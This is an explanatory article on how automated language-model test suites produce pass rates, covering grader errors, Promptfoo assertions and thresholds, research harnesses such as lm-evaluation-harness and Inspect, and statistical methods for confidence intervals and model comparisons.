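# Automated test suites and pass rates as evidence of language model quality

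## What is a language model test suite, and what is a pass rate meant to show?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Because it will respond to almost any request, its developers and customers need a way to find out what it does well. An automated test suite is a fixed set of prompts, with rules for running them and marking the answers. It produces a pass rate, which is the share of test cases that the model passes.

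Suppose an online shop wants a language model to answer its customers and builds a test suite for it. In one test case, the prompt contains the shop's policy, which allows returns within 30 days of delivery, and a message from a customer who received a parcel on 3 March and asks whether it can still be returned today, 5 April. The model replies, "No, the return period ended on 2 April." The shop's engineers have decided that an answer to this message passes if it starts with "No", so the software records a pass. If the suite holds 200 cases and 170 of them pass, the pass rate is 85%.

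To get that figure, the engineers had to make several choices, which teams often record in a configuration file. They chose the test cases, each a message with its marking rule. They wrote a prompt template, the fixed text (here the returns policy) into which each message goes. They picked the model settings, such as the model version and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They also needed a harness, the software that sends the prompts, collects the outputs and runs the grader. The grader decides whether each output passes, and it can be a rule like "starts with No", a program that runs code, or a second language model that marks against written criteria.

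The sixth choice, the rule for totalling, can change the reported pass rate substantially. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide by the developer of the Claude models, a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. It succeeds at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time. One team could therefore report 42% and another 98% for the same model, and both figures would be accurate.

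### Public benchmarks, private suites and agent tests

A benchmark is a test suite published for comparing models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a groove in a surface served as the reference point for measuring heights. Shared benchmarks became the norm in machine learning after AI projects repeatedly failed to deliver what they had promised. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that the American defence research agency DARPA had funded ambitious AI projects for years and could not tell whether any of them had made progress. In the late 1980s it began to set concrete problems, with public data for building systems and unseen data for scoring them. This approach is still in use, although the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning"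 in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

Private product suites, including the shop's, draw more on the unit test, a small check that programmers write for one piece of code and run again after every change. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. It distinguishes suites that test for new abilities from regression suites, which check that old abilities still work. A suite for new abilities should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement, while a regression suite should stay near 100%. A pass rate of 60% might therefore be promising for new abilities but a serious problem on a regression suite.

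Many tests, like the shop's, involve one prompt and one answer. In an agent test, the model works over many turns with tools such as a web browser or a database. A surrounding program called a scaffold supplies the tools and feeds back the results, so the pass rate measures the model and the scaffold together. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but as Anthropic points out, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, the agent gets bug reports from public Python projects, and the grader runs each project's own tests to check that the repair fixes the bug without breaking anything that worked before.

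### Who relies on pass rates

Developers routinely report benchmark scores when they launch a model. The scores matter commercially, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing OpenAI used to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Buyers read the scores too. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's notice announcing the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, links good practice to procurement decisions but acknowledges that such tests cannot serve every purpose.

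Software teams often use the pass rate as a release gate. They run their suite on every change and every new model version, and hold back any that lower the rate.

Governments also use benchmark results. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models are classed as carrying systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. A code of practice for providers of such models requires evidence that evaluations are valid and reproducible, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members.

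What a pass rate needs to show depends on how it will be used. For a launch announcement, it has to do little more than rank the model against others. A shop needs it to predict how well the model will work for its own customers. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs it to show something close to the most the model can do, so a low pass rate from a badly prompted model would be falsely reassuring.

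### Correct answers and passing answers

The shop's rule, "starts with No", looks sensible until someone reads the answers. There are four possibilities:

| | Grader marks pass | Grader marks fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer correct** | "No, the return period ended on 2 April." | "Sorry, the return period ended on 2 April." (false failure) |
| **Answer incorrect** | "No problem, just send it back." (false pass) | "Yes, you still have time." |

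The harness reports how many answers the grader accepted, not how many were correct. Suppose that 160 of the shop's 200 answers are correct, and that the grader rejects 8 of those and accepts 18 of the 40 wrong ones. The suite then reports 152 + 18 = 170 passes, or 85%, for a model that is right 80% of the time. A model that answered 170 correctly would also score 85% if the grader made no mistakes. In general, if *a* is the share of answers that are correct, *m* the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and *w* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the pass rate is *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*w*.

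Real graders sometimes fail good answers and pass bad ones. Anthropic reports that one grader failed a model for answering "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" score perfectly. Guessing two other breeds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier counts as an error, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street.

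Even with a perfect grader, an answer in the top left cell of the table can be correct by accident. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows 60 answers and guesses the rest will average 70 correct. The model may also use a shortcut. If nearly all the returns questions in the shop's suite concern late parcels, a model that refuses every return will do very well on them. A competent pass, a lucky guess, a shortcut and a false pass each add one to the total.

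In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList to catch models that rely on shortcuts. It applies behavioural testing, a method from software engineering, to language models. Without looking at the model's internals, the tester lists the skills a task requires and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test, modelled on the unit test, is a set of easy cases that target one behaviour, such as checking that a model that classifies text as positive or negative doesn't label "The food is not poor" as negative. An invariance test changes an irrelevant detail, such as the name of a city, and the model fails if its output changes. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline shouldn't make the model rate the message as more positive. Templates with interchangeable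 words turn each idea into hundreds of cases.

Google's commercial sentiment service failed 54.2% of the "not poor" cases and 20.8% of the cases in which only a place name had changed. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences containing negation in a standard benchmark. But when Ribeiro and colleagues put neutral words between the negation and the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", the models failed 74.0% and 30.2% of the cases. Their high benchmark scores were therefore not evidence that they could handle negation reliably.

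CheckList also helped people find faults. In a two-hour trial with 18 practitioners, those working without it found an average of 2.2 significant bugs each, while those given its templates and list of skills found 6.2. But passing CheckList tests is limited evidence of quality. When the commercial models passed some simple fairness tests, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the models were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

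### From one verdict to a claim about use

The shop mainly wants to know how the model will treat customers next month, rather than how it handled 200 old messages. To find out, it has to move from "this output passed" to "the model passes the suite at this rate", then to "the model has this ability", and finally to "the model will do well in use". Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, taught examiners to treat each such step as a separate inference that needs its own support. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) lists scoring, generalization and extrapolation as the minimum inferences in Kane's account. Freiesleben and Zezulka have adapted the approach to machine learning benchmarks and set out what each inference assumes.

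If the individual verdicts are right and the totalling rule suits the purpose, calculating a suite's pass rate is simple arithmetic. Treating that rate as the model's rate on *further* questions of the same kind requires more assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient: the test data must be independent of the model, which rules out having trained the model on them; the cases must be independent draws from one population; and there must be enough of them. Test writers seldom draw cases at random, so suites seldom meet the second condition. Recht and colleagues tested the inference in 2019 by collecting new pictures for ImageNet using the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking held. This suggests that a benchmark can show fairly well which model is better even when it is a poor guide to how often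 either will be right.

A pass rate is also of little use if it is unreliable. Reliability is how far a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement, and it can be imperfect even in a mature system such as school examinations. Ofqual's *Summary of the final report of the Technical Advisory Group*, from the regulator of examinations in England, distinguishes consistency between markers, within a paper, and between equivalent papers. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That’s the good news…* (2019), a blog post from a higher education think tank, uses the regulator's study of double-marked scripts to report that, on average, about one grade in four would change if a senior examiner marked the script again. Language model suites have a source of variation that a finished exam script lacks, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently on the next run. Reliability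 alone doesn't show that a test is sound, though, since the shop's rule will pass "No problem, just send it back" every time.

Inferring an ability from a pass rate depends on construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability it is named for. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes a 1927 definition of validity as "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". A geography exam that asked only about capital cities could be reliable without measuring knowledge of geography as a whole. For benchmarks, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask that the problem capture the essentials of the task, that the data cover its full range, and that the metric reflect success at it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that gaps in construct validity were prevalent.

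Pass rates are hard to interpret partly because one set of results fits several descriptions of what a model can do. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores well on legal questions whose source texts come with the prompt. Its successes fit "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about a text supplied" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. These descriptions imply the same results on every test item but different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law itself. Adding more questions of the same type therefore won't show which description is correct.

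The last step, to performance in use, requires predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts a later outcome. Ofqual gives the example of a geography GCSE, usually taken at 16, and asks whether it enables students to go on to study geography at A level, if that is its main use. The exam might cover the syllabus fairly and still predict poorly how students do later. For language models, the equivalent evidence is a comparison of suite scores with performance in use across several models.

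Good evidence about each step may not show that the whole tool works. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of such supplied-text questions correctly, and a separate study in which lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both figures can be sound while the tool overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests, leaving those memos defective. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers were looking for invented cases rather than missing ones. Something similar has happened with products on the market. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (fabricated or false statements) based on how the tools were built. Magesh and colleagues, whose 2025 evaluation Reynolds cites, then found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to products from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

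A firm can avoid much of this chain by testing the tool on its own work. If it samples its research requests and checks the resulting memos after a lawyer has reviewed them, it can decide whether to use the tool for similar requests without settling whether the model "reasons" about law.

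## How does a test configuration turn prompts into a pass rate?

The shop's first rule, "starts with No", only works for replies to customers who have missed the deadline. Someone who asks how long refunds are available needs a different answer, so each test case in the shop's configuration file has its own conditions. Promptfoo is a widely used open-source tool that runs such files. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo and continue the open-source project.

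A file for the shop's customer-support suite could start like this, with placeholders for the names of the models:

```yaml
prompts:
  - file://short_instructions.txt
  - file://long_instructions.txt
providers:
  - company-a:model-a
  - company-b:model-b
tests:
  - vars:
      question: How long do I have to get a refund?
    threshold: 0.6
    assert:
      - type: contains
        value: 30 days
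      - type: word-count
        value:
          max: 99
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: Is polite
```

The two files under `prompts` are alternative prompt templates, and each ends with the variable `{{question}}`. Each entry under `tests` is a test case. Its `vars` supply the customer's message, and its `assert` block lists assertions, which are conditions that an output should meet. Here the correct answer is that the shop gives refunds within 30 days. The assertions check that the output contains the phrase "30 days", has fewer than 100 words and has a polite tone.

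### Running every combination

The harness puts each customer message into each prompt and sends the result to each model. With 200 test cases, two prompts and two models, there are 200 × 2 × 2 = 800 outputs to grade. The politeness check needs a second model to do the grading, so if every case includes that check, the shop also pays for 800 grading calls.

One entry can produce several test cases. If a variable has a list of values, Promptfoo runs all the combinations, so an entry in Promptfoo's *Configuration* with three languages and three greetings produces nine prompts. If the shop lists nine wordings of its refund question, a single error about the refund policy can count as nine failures in the pass rate.

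The results form a grid, with a row for each test case and a column for each pairing of a prompt with a model. Suppose there are 200 test cases and four pairings, which pass 170, 150, 130 and 110 of them. Their pass rates are 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%. The rate over all 800 outputs is 560/800, or 70%, which isn't the pass rate of any pairing. The 85% is for a model with a particular prompt, and the same model may have one of the lower rates with a different prompt.

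### What the assertions check

Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics* covers dozens of assertion types. These are the main kinds, with the mistakes each could make on the refund question:

| Kind of assertion | Passes when | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (`equals`) | The whole output is identical to the expected text | Fails "Refunds within 30 days." if the expected text has no full stop |
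| Contains (`contains`) | The expected text appears anywhere in the output | Fails "within thirty days" |
| Valid JSON (`is-json`) | The whole output is valid JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data | Passes `{"refund_days": 14}` |
| Similarity (`similar`) | The output is close enough in meaning to the expected text | May pass "refunds within 14 days" |
| Custom code (`javascript`, `python`) | The team's own function accepts the output | Depends on the code |
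| Model-graded rubric (`llm-rubric`) | A second model decides that the output meets a written criterion | Depends on the criterion and the grader |

A team can tighten the JSON check by giving it a schema, which lists the required fields and the values each may take. A schema that allows only 30 would reject the 14. The similarity check uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Promptfoo compares the lists for the output and the reference text by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. By default it passes a score of 0.75 or higher. "Within 14 days" and "within 30 days" share most of their words and their subject, so similarity is a poor way to check a number.

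A simple rule can pass a wrong answer, as an example in Promptfoo's documentation shows. The suite of 15 riddles in *Getting started* includes one in which David's father has three sons, Snap, Crackle and a third whom the model has to name. The assertion only checks whether the reply contains the word "David", so the wrong answer "David's father called him Pop" would pass. The same suite requires each reply to arrive within 60 seconds and to cost no more than 15 cents, so a correct solution that takes 61 seconds fails. Its pass rate therefore measures speed and price as well as skill at riddles.

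Custom code can return a number instead of a yes or no. Another example from the same guide gives full marks to replies of up to 100 characters, then reduces the score steadily to zero at 1,000.

With a rubric, the harness sends the output and the criterion to the grading model, which normally returns a verdict, a score and a reason. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* explains what happens when these are incomplete or conflict. If the assertion has no threshold, an explicit verdict decides the result. If the grader returns only a score, any score above zero passes, so a reply that gets 0.1 out of 1 for politeness passes. If the assertion has a threshold, the output passes only if the score reaches it and the grader doesn't return an explicit "fail".

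Unless the team names a grading model, Promptfoo also picks one based on which companies' access keys it finds on the computer. Two engineers could therefore run the same file and have different models grade the answers. Anyone who plans to compare pass rates should name the grader in the file, however accurate model graders are.

### Weights and thresholds

Each assertion contributes a score, usually 0 or 1, and each has a weight, which is 1 unless the team changes it. The score of the test case is the weighted average:

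score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … )

In an example from Promptfoo's *Assertions & metrics*, one assertion requires the output to equal "Hello world" and has a weight of 2. Another requires the output to contain "world" and has a weight of 1. The output "Goodbye world" fails the first and passes the second, so its score is 1/3.

Whether a test case passes depends on whether it has its own threshold. Without one, every assertion has to pass, except those with a weight of zero, which only record a measurement. If the test case has a threshold, it passes when the average score reaches that threshold, even if an assertion fails. For example, "Goodbye world" fails with a threshold of 0.5 but passes with a threshold of 0.2. Adding a threshold therefore usually makes a test case easier to pass.

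The shop gave its three assertions equal weights and set the threshold at 0.6. Here is how five replies to the refund question would do, assuming that the model grader finds them all polite:

| Reply | "30 days" | Under 100 words | Polite | Score | Threshold 0.6 | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can get a refund within 30 days." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | pass | pass |
| "Sorry, no refunds within 30 days." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | pass | pass |
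| "Happy to help! You can get a refund within 14 days." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | pass | fail |
| "Happy to help! You have thirty days to get a refund." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | pass | fail |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | pass | fail |

The reply "Sorry, no refunds within 30 days" gets full marks even though it states the opposite of the policy, because the `contains` rule ignores the word "no". The reply with 14 days fails the only assertion that checks the facts, but it still passes because it is short and polite. With three equally weighted assertions and a threshold of 0.6, meeting any two is enough. If all 200 test cases followed this pattern, a program that sent every customer the same one-line apology would have a pass rate of 100%.

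The engineers may have had a good reason for choosing 0.6. "You have thirty days" is correct, but without a threshold it would fail. However, it gets the same result on every assertion as the reply with 14 days, so no choice of weights can separate them. If the shop doubles the weight of "30 days", both replies drop to 2/4, or 0.5, and both fail. The incorrect reply "Sorry, no refunds within 30 days" passes every assertion, so it passes under any weighting. To fix these verdicts, the shop has to change the assertions.

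The suite as a whole also has a threshold. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the tool reports failure to the software that started it if the pass rate is below 100%, unless the team sets a lower minimum. The shop's 85% would therefore block a release by default. The sample release gate in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* sets the minimum at 95%. Either minimum is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a pass for a single case.

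### How research harnesses find the answer

Researchers who run public benchmarks often use other harnesses, such as lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, and Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). These follow much the same steps as Promptfoo, but many of their questions have one short correct answer, and the harness has to identify which answer the model gave.

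On multiple-choice questions, lm-evaluation-harness can do this without asking the model to write anything. A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The harness attaches each option to the question in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens:

score(option) = Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens of the option)

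The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Each extra token adds another negative number, so long options tend to score lower. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* compares several ways to correct for this. Suppose the question is how long customers have to return a parcel. The option "14 days" scores −4.2 and the correct option, "30 days from delivery", scores −6.3, so the harness picks the wrong one. If it divides each score by the option's length, 7 and 21 characters, the scores become −0.6 and −0.3, and it picks the correct one. For multiple-choice tasks, lm-evaluation-harness reports accuracy both without this correction, as `acc`, and with it, as `acc_norm`, which divides by bytes rather than characters. A reader who sees only "accuracy" can't tell which one a developer chose.

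Developers can choose a correction because it raises the score. For three benchmarks, OpenAI's results for its GPT-3 model used another correction, which measures how much the question raises the probability of each option. EleutherAI notes that the only justification for using it on those three was that it improved performance.

Comparing probabilities requires access to them, which a customer of a hosted model may not have. It also tests something slightly different from what users experience, since a model might give the right option the highest probability but reach a wrong one when it writes out its reasoning. The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then extract the answer with a pattern. A typical pattern in lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* matches the words "The answer is" and extracts the number that follows. If a model ends with "so she has 18 eggs left", it has answered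 the question, but the pattern extracts no number to compare with the answer key.

A reply's score may depend on where the correct answer appears in it. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* explains that Inspect's `match` rule checks by default whether the output ends with the expected answer. If a model is asked for the capital of France, the rule accepts "The capital of France is Paris" but marks "Paris is the capital of France" wrong. The `includes` rule would accept both replies, but it would also accept "It isn't Paris".

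In Inspect, a reply that lacks the required pattern counts as incorrect and stays in the total, though the log records that the format was the problem. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but words 10 of those answers in a way the pattern misses. It scores 80%, and ranks below a weaker model that gets 85 right and always follows the format. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), a study of multiple-choice testing, warns that evaluation methods can produce misleading comparisons like this, especially when models write freely before they choose an option.

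Whether the 80% is unfair depends on what the test is for. If a hospital wants to know how much medicine a model knows, the missing 10 points are a measurement error. If a program has to read the model's answer from a fixed line, a reply it can't read is useless, and 80% is the right figure. With the log of format failures, a team can calculate the pass rate for either purpose.

Extraction can also fail on the grader's output. Inspect's standard model grader has to write "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and the harness finds the grade by matching a pattern, as UK AISI's *Model Graded* describes. If the pattern finds no grade, Inspect drops the case from the total. That is reasonable, since a missing grade isn't evidence against the model under test. But if long or unusual answers lead to missing grades more often, the remaining cases will no longer be typical of the suite.

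### How the total changes the headline

Once every output has a verdict, the team has to decide whether to average over cases or over categories. Suppose 150 of the shop's 200 test cases are about deliveries and 50 are about refunds, and the best pairing passes 141 of the delivery cases (94%) and 29 of the refund cases (58%). Averaging over cases gives 170/200, or 85%. Averaging over the two categories gives (94 + 58)/2, or 76%.

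Harnesses support both methods. MMLU, a benchmark of 57 question sets, averages over questions, which is also the default in lm-evaluation-harness' *Groups & Benchmarks*. A subject with 200 questions then counts four times as much as one with 50. The shop's own messages are a better guide to which average it needs. If three quarters of them are about deliveries, the right average is 85%, and if half are about refunds, it is 76%. The 58% pass rate on refunds may matter more than either average, since a wrong answer about a refund can cost the shop money.

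Partial credit makes a bigger difference. Suppose each of the 200 cases has three equally weighted assertions, and 120 replies meet all three, 50 meet two and 30 meet one. With the shop's threshold of 0.6, the first two groups pass, so the pass rate is 170/200, or 85%. Without a threshold, only the 120 complete replies pass, and the same replies get a rate of 60%. If the shop reports the average score instead, they get (120 + 50 × ⅔ + 30 × ⅓)/200, or about 82%.

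When a model attempts each problem more than once, the pass rate also depends on how the attempts are graded. One set-up in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation generates 64 solutions to each mathematics problem and grades them in three ways: by the first solution, by the most common answer among the first eight, and by the most common answer among all 64. If 40 of the 64 solutions reach the right answer but the first one doesn't, the problem counts as a failure under the first method and a pass under the last.

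The team also has to decide whether to count test cases that produced no usable answer. In April 2025 the software developer Simon Willison tried out a suite of questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (Willison, 2025) reports 78 successes, 47 failures and 50 errors, for which Promptfoo printed a pass rate of 44.57% (78/175). The errors occurred because he had stored his access key for Google's models under the wrong name. Without them, the rate is 62.4% (78/125). The sample script for release gates in Promptfoo's current documentation would report this higher rate, because it divides successes by successes plus failures.

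Dropping the errors makes sense in Willison's case, because the mistake had nothing to do with the quality of any model. It makes less sense for timeouts, which Promptfoo also records as errors. If 10 of the 30 shop cases that didn't pass had timed out, leaving them out would raise the rate from 85% to 170/190, or 89.5%. For a customer, getting no reply is still a failure, and leaving timeouts out favours slow models, particularly if they run out of time on the hardest questions.

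By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error, and a team that wants to continue has to change the setting. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four cases: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one error during scoring and one grader verdict that the harness can't read. If the run continues, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. Another setting makes Inspect grade whatever the model had produced before an error interrupted it. With that setting, if the error in the third case had interrupted the model instead of the scoring, and the unfinished answer was wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3. Inspect also records how many cases it scored, and a pass rate is much easier to interpret alongside that number.

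Refusals are harder to classify because the model did respond. When Inspect's graders detect a refusal, they give it a zero and keep it in the total. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, 72 of them correctly, and declines the other 20. It scores 72% if refusals count as failures and 90% if the team drops them. The first score measures how often a user gets a correct answer, and the second measures how often the model is correct when it answers.

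Refusing may be the correct response to a harmful request, so a suite that mixes ordinary and harmful requests must specify for each case whether a refusal passes. Promptfoo has an `is-refusal` assertion for cases where it does, which checks for common phrases such as "I cannot assist with that" and for refusals reported by the model's provider. A model that refuses in less common words could fail this assertion.

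## How much would the score change if the run were repeated or set up differently?

The shop's 85% comes from one run of one suite. If the engineers ran it again, the model might word some answers differently and pass 168 or 173 cases. With 200 other customer messages, the score would probably change more. Statistical methods can estimate the size of both effects. The score also depends on the prompt, the scaffold and the computers, and the engineers would have to change these and rerun the suite to find out how much.

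### The standard error

Suppose the 200 messages are a random sample of all the messages the shop receives, and that the model would pass on a share *p* of them. Score each case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average score is *p*, and so is the average squared score, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance of one case is the average square minus the square of the average, or *p* − *p*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent cases divides the variance by *n*. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's pass rate and *p*:

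SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The shop doesn't know *p*, so it uses the 0.85 it observed and gets a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. In large samples, the pass rate is within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. The shop's 95% confidence interval is therefore about 80% to 90%. Halving the interval's width would take 800 cases.

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small suites. If a model passes all 20 cases of a starter suite, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tens of thousands of suites with known true pass rates. With 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

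They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that *p* rather than from the observed rate. For 20 passes out of 20, it gives 84% to 100%. For the shop's 170 out of 200, it gives 79% to 89%, so the choice of method hardly matters at that sample size.

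### These cases, or all cases like them

The shop's interval describes its whole stream of customer messages, so an engineer who only cares about the 200 cases in the file needs a different one. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the announcement of a report from February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the score across the larger class of similar questions. If the model gave identical answers on every run, the shop would know the model's benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain by 5 points in either direction. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

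Benchmark accuracy is usually the right measure for a regression suite. The shop needs generalized accuracy and a fair sample to predict next month's results. If the engineers picked the 200 messages because earlier models got them wrong, no formula can turn the result into an estimate of accuracy for customers in general.

NIST also fitted generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. In its simplest form, such a model sets the log-odds of a pass equal to the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. This method can also help identify odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers'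 labels.

### Running each case several times

Some of the variance comes from the choice of cases and some from the model's varying answers to the same case. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If the model attempts each case *K* times, then

SE² = (variance between cases + average variance within a case/*K*)/*n*

Extra attempts shrink only the second term. If a model passes 170 of the shop's cases every time and fails the other 30 every time, running the suite five times adds no information, and the standard error stays at 2.5 points. If a model instead has an 85% chance of passing each case, five runs cut the standard error to 1.1 points. An engineer who put all 1,000 results into the first formula would get 1.1 points for both models. The right method is to average the attempts at each case and then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

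Most models fall somewhere between those extremes. In Miller's example, the chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the cases. Two attempts per case reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to stop the answers from varying, unless the model will run that way in use. At temperature zero, a model that normally gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time would always get it right, and one that gets it right 40% of the time would always get it wrong. In a similar example, this triples the variance between cases, making it as large as the total variance from a single attempt at the normal temperature, so the tester gains no precision.

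Setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop an agent's score from varying between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The pass rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from single runs.

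### Related cases

The formulas so far assume independent cases, but suppose the shop's suite consists of 20 questions in ten wordings each. Survey statisticians handle such clusters with the design effect, the factor by which they inflate the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With *ρ* = 0.74 and *m* = 10, the design effect is 7.7, so the shop's 200 cases carry as much information as 26 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.5 to 7 points, and the interval widens to about 71% to 99%.

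A tester can estimate the effect from the results themselves. Miller's clustered standard error takes every pair of cases in the same cluster, multiplies their distances from the average score, and adds the products to the ordinary variance:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

"Adding Error Bars to Evals" adjusts the standard error of a score to account for groups of related questions. For Anthropic's models, this adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages, and raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

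The value of 0.74 comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which tested a small mathematics model on problems that a benchmark generates by changing the details in templates. The standard deviation of the pass rate between draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95% interval was just as narrow as with 100, and it contained the right value only 51% of the time. Tasks from the same code repository were much less alike than problems from the same template. Drawing 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

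Corrections such as Miller's also need a fair number of clusters. Qiu tried a similar correction, resampling whole templates from a set of only ten, and the intervals contained the right value just 85% of the time. Estimating *ρ* from earlier results on other questions raised this to 93% or more for single-attempt pass rates.

### Comparing two models

Suppose the shop is considering a cheaper model that passes 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%. If the engineers treat the two pass rates as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.8²) = 3.8 points. The interval for the 5-point gap then runs from −2 to 12, so they can't rule out that the models are equally good.

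But both models answered the same messages, and the harness has the result for each one:

| | Cheaper model passes | Cheaper model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Current model passes** | 155 | 15 |
| **Current model fails** | 5 | 25 |

The difference between the models is +1 in 15 cases, −1 in 5 and zero in the other 180. Its variance is 20/200 − 0.05² = 0.0975, which gives a standard error of √(0.0975/200), or 2.2 points. The interval is now 0.7 to 9.3 points, so the current model is probably better. The interval is narrower because cases that both models pass or both fail cancel out. If the same totals had come from 40 cases that only the current model passed and 30 that only the cheaper one passed, the standard error would be 4.2 points and the interval would include zero. Someone comparing two launch announcements sees only the totals, so they can't do the paired test.

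The same arithmetic shows how many cases a suite needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, Miller gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference)/*δ*²

With a variance of 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 independent questions. The shop's 200 cases can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points. If the shop uses those cases and this test to decide whether to release, it will miss a real 3-point decline nearly three-quarters of the time.

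### At least once, or every time

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a case passes, and its estimator is from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). For customer service, where consistency matters more, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts pass. If *c* of *n* attempts at a case pass, the estimates for that case are

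pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

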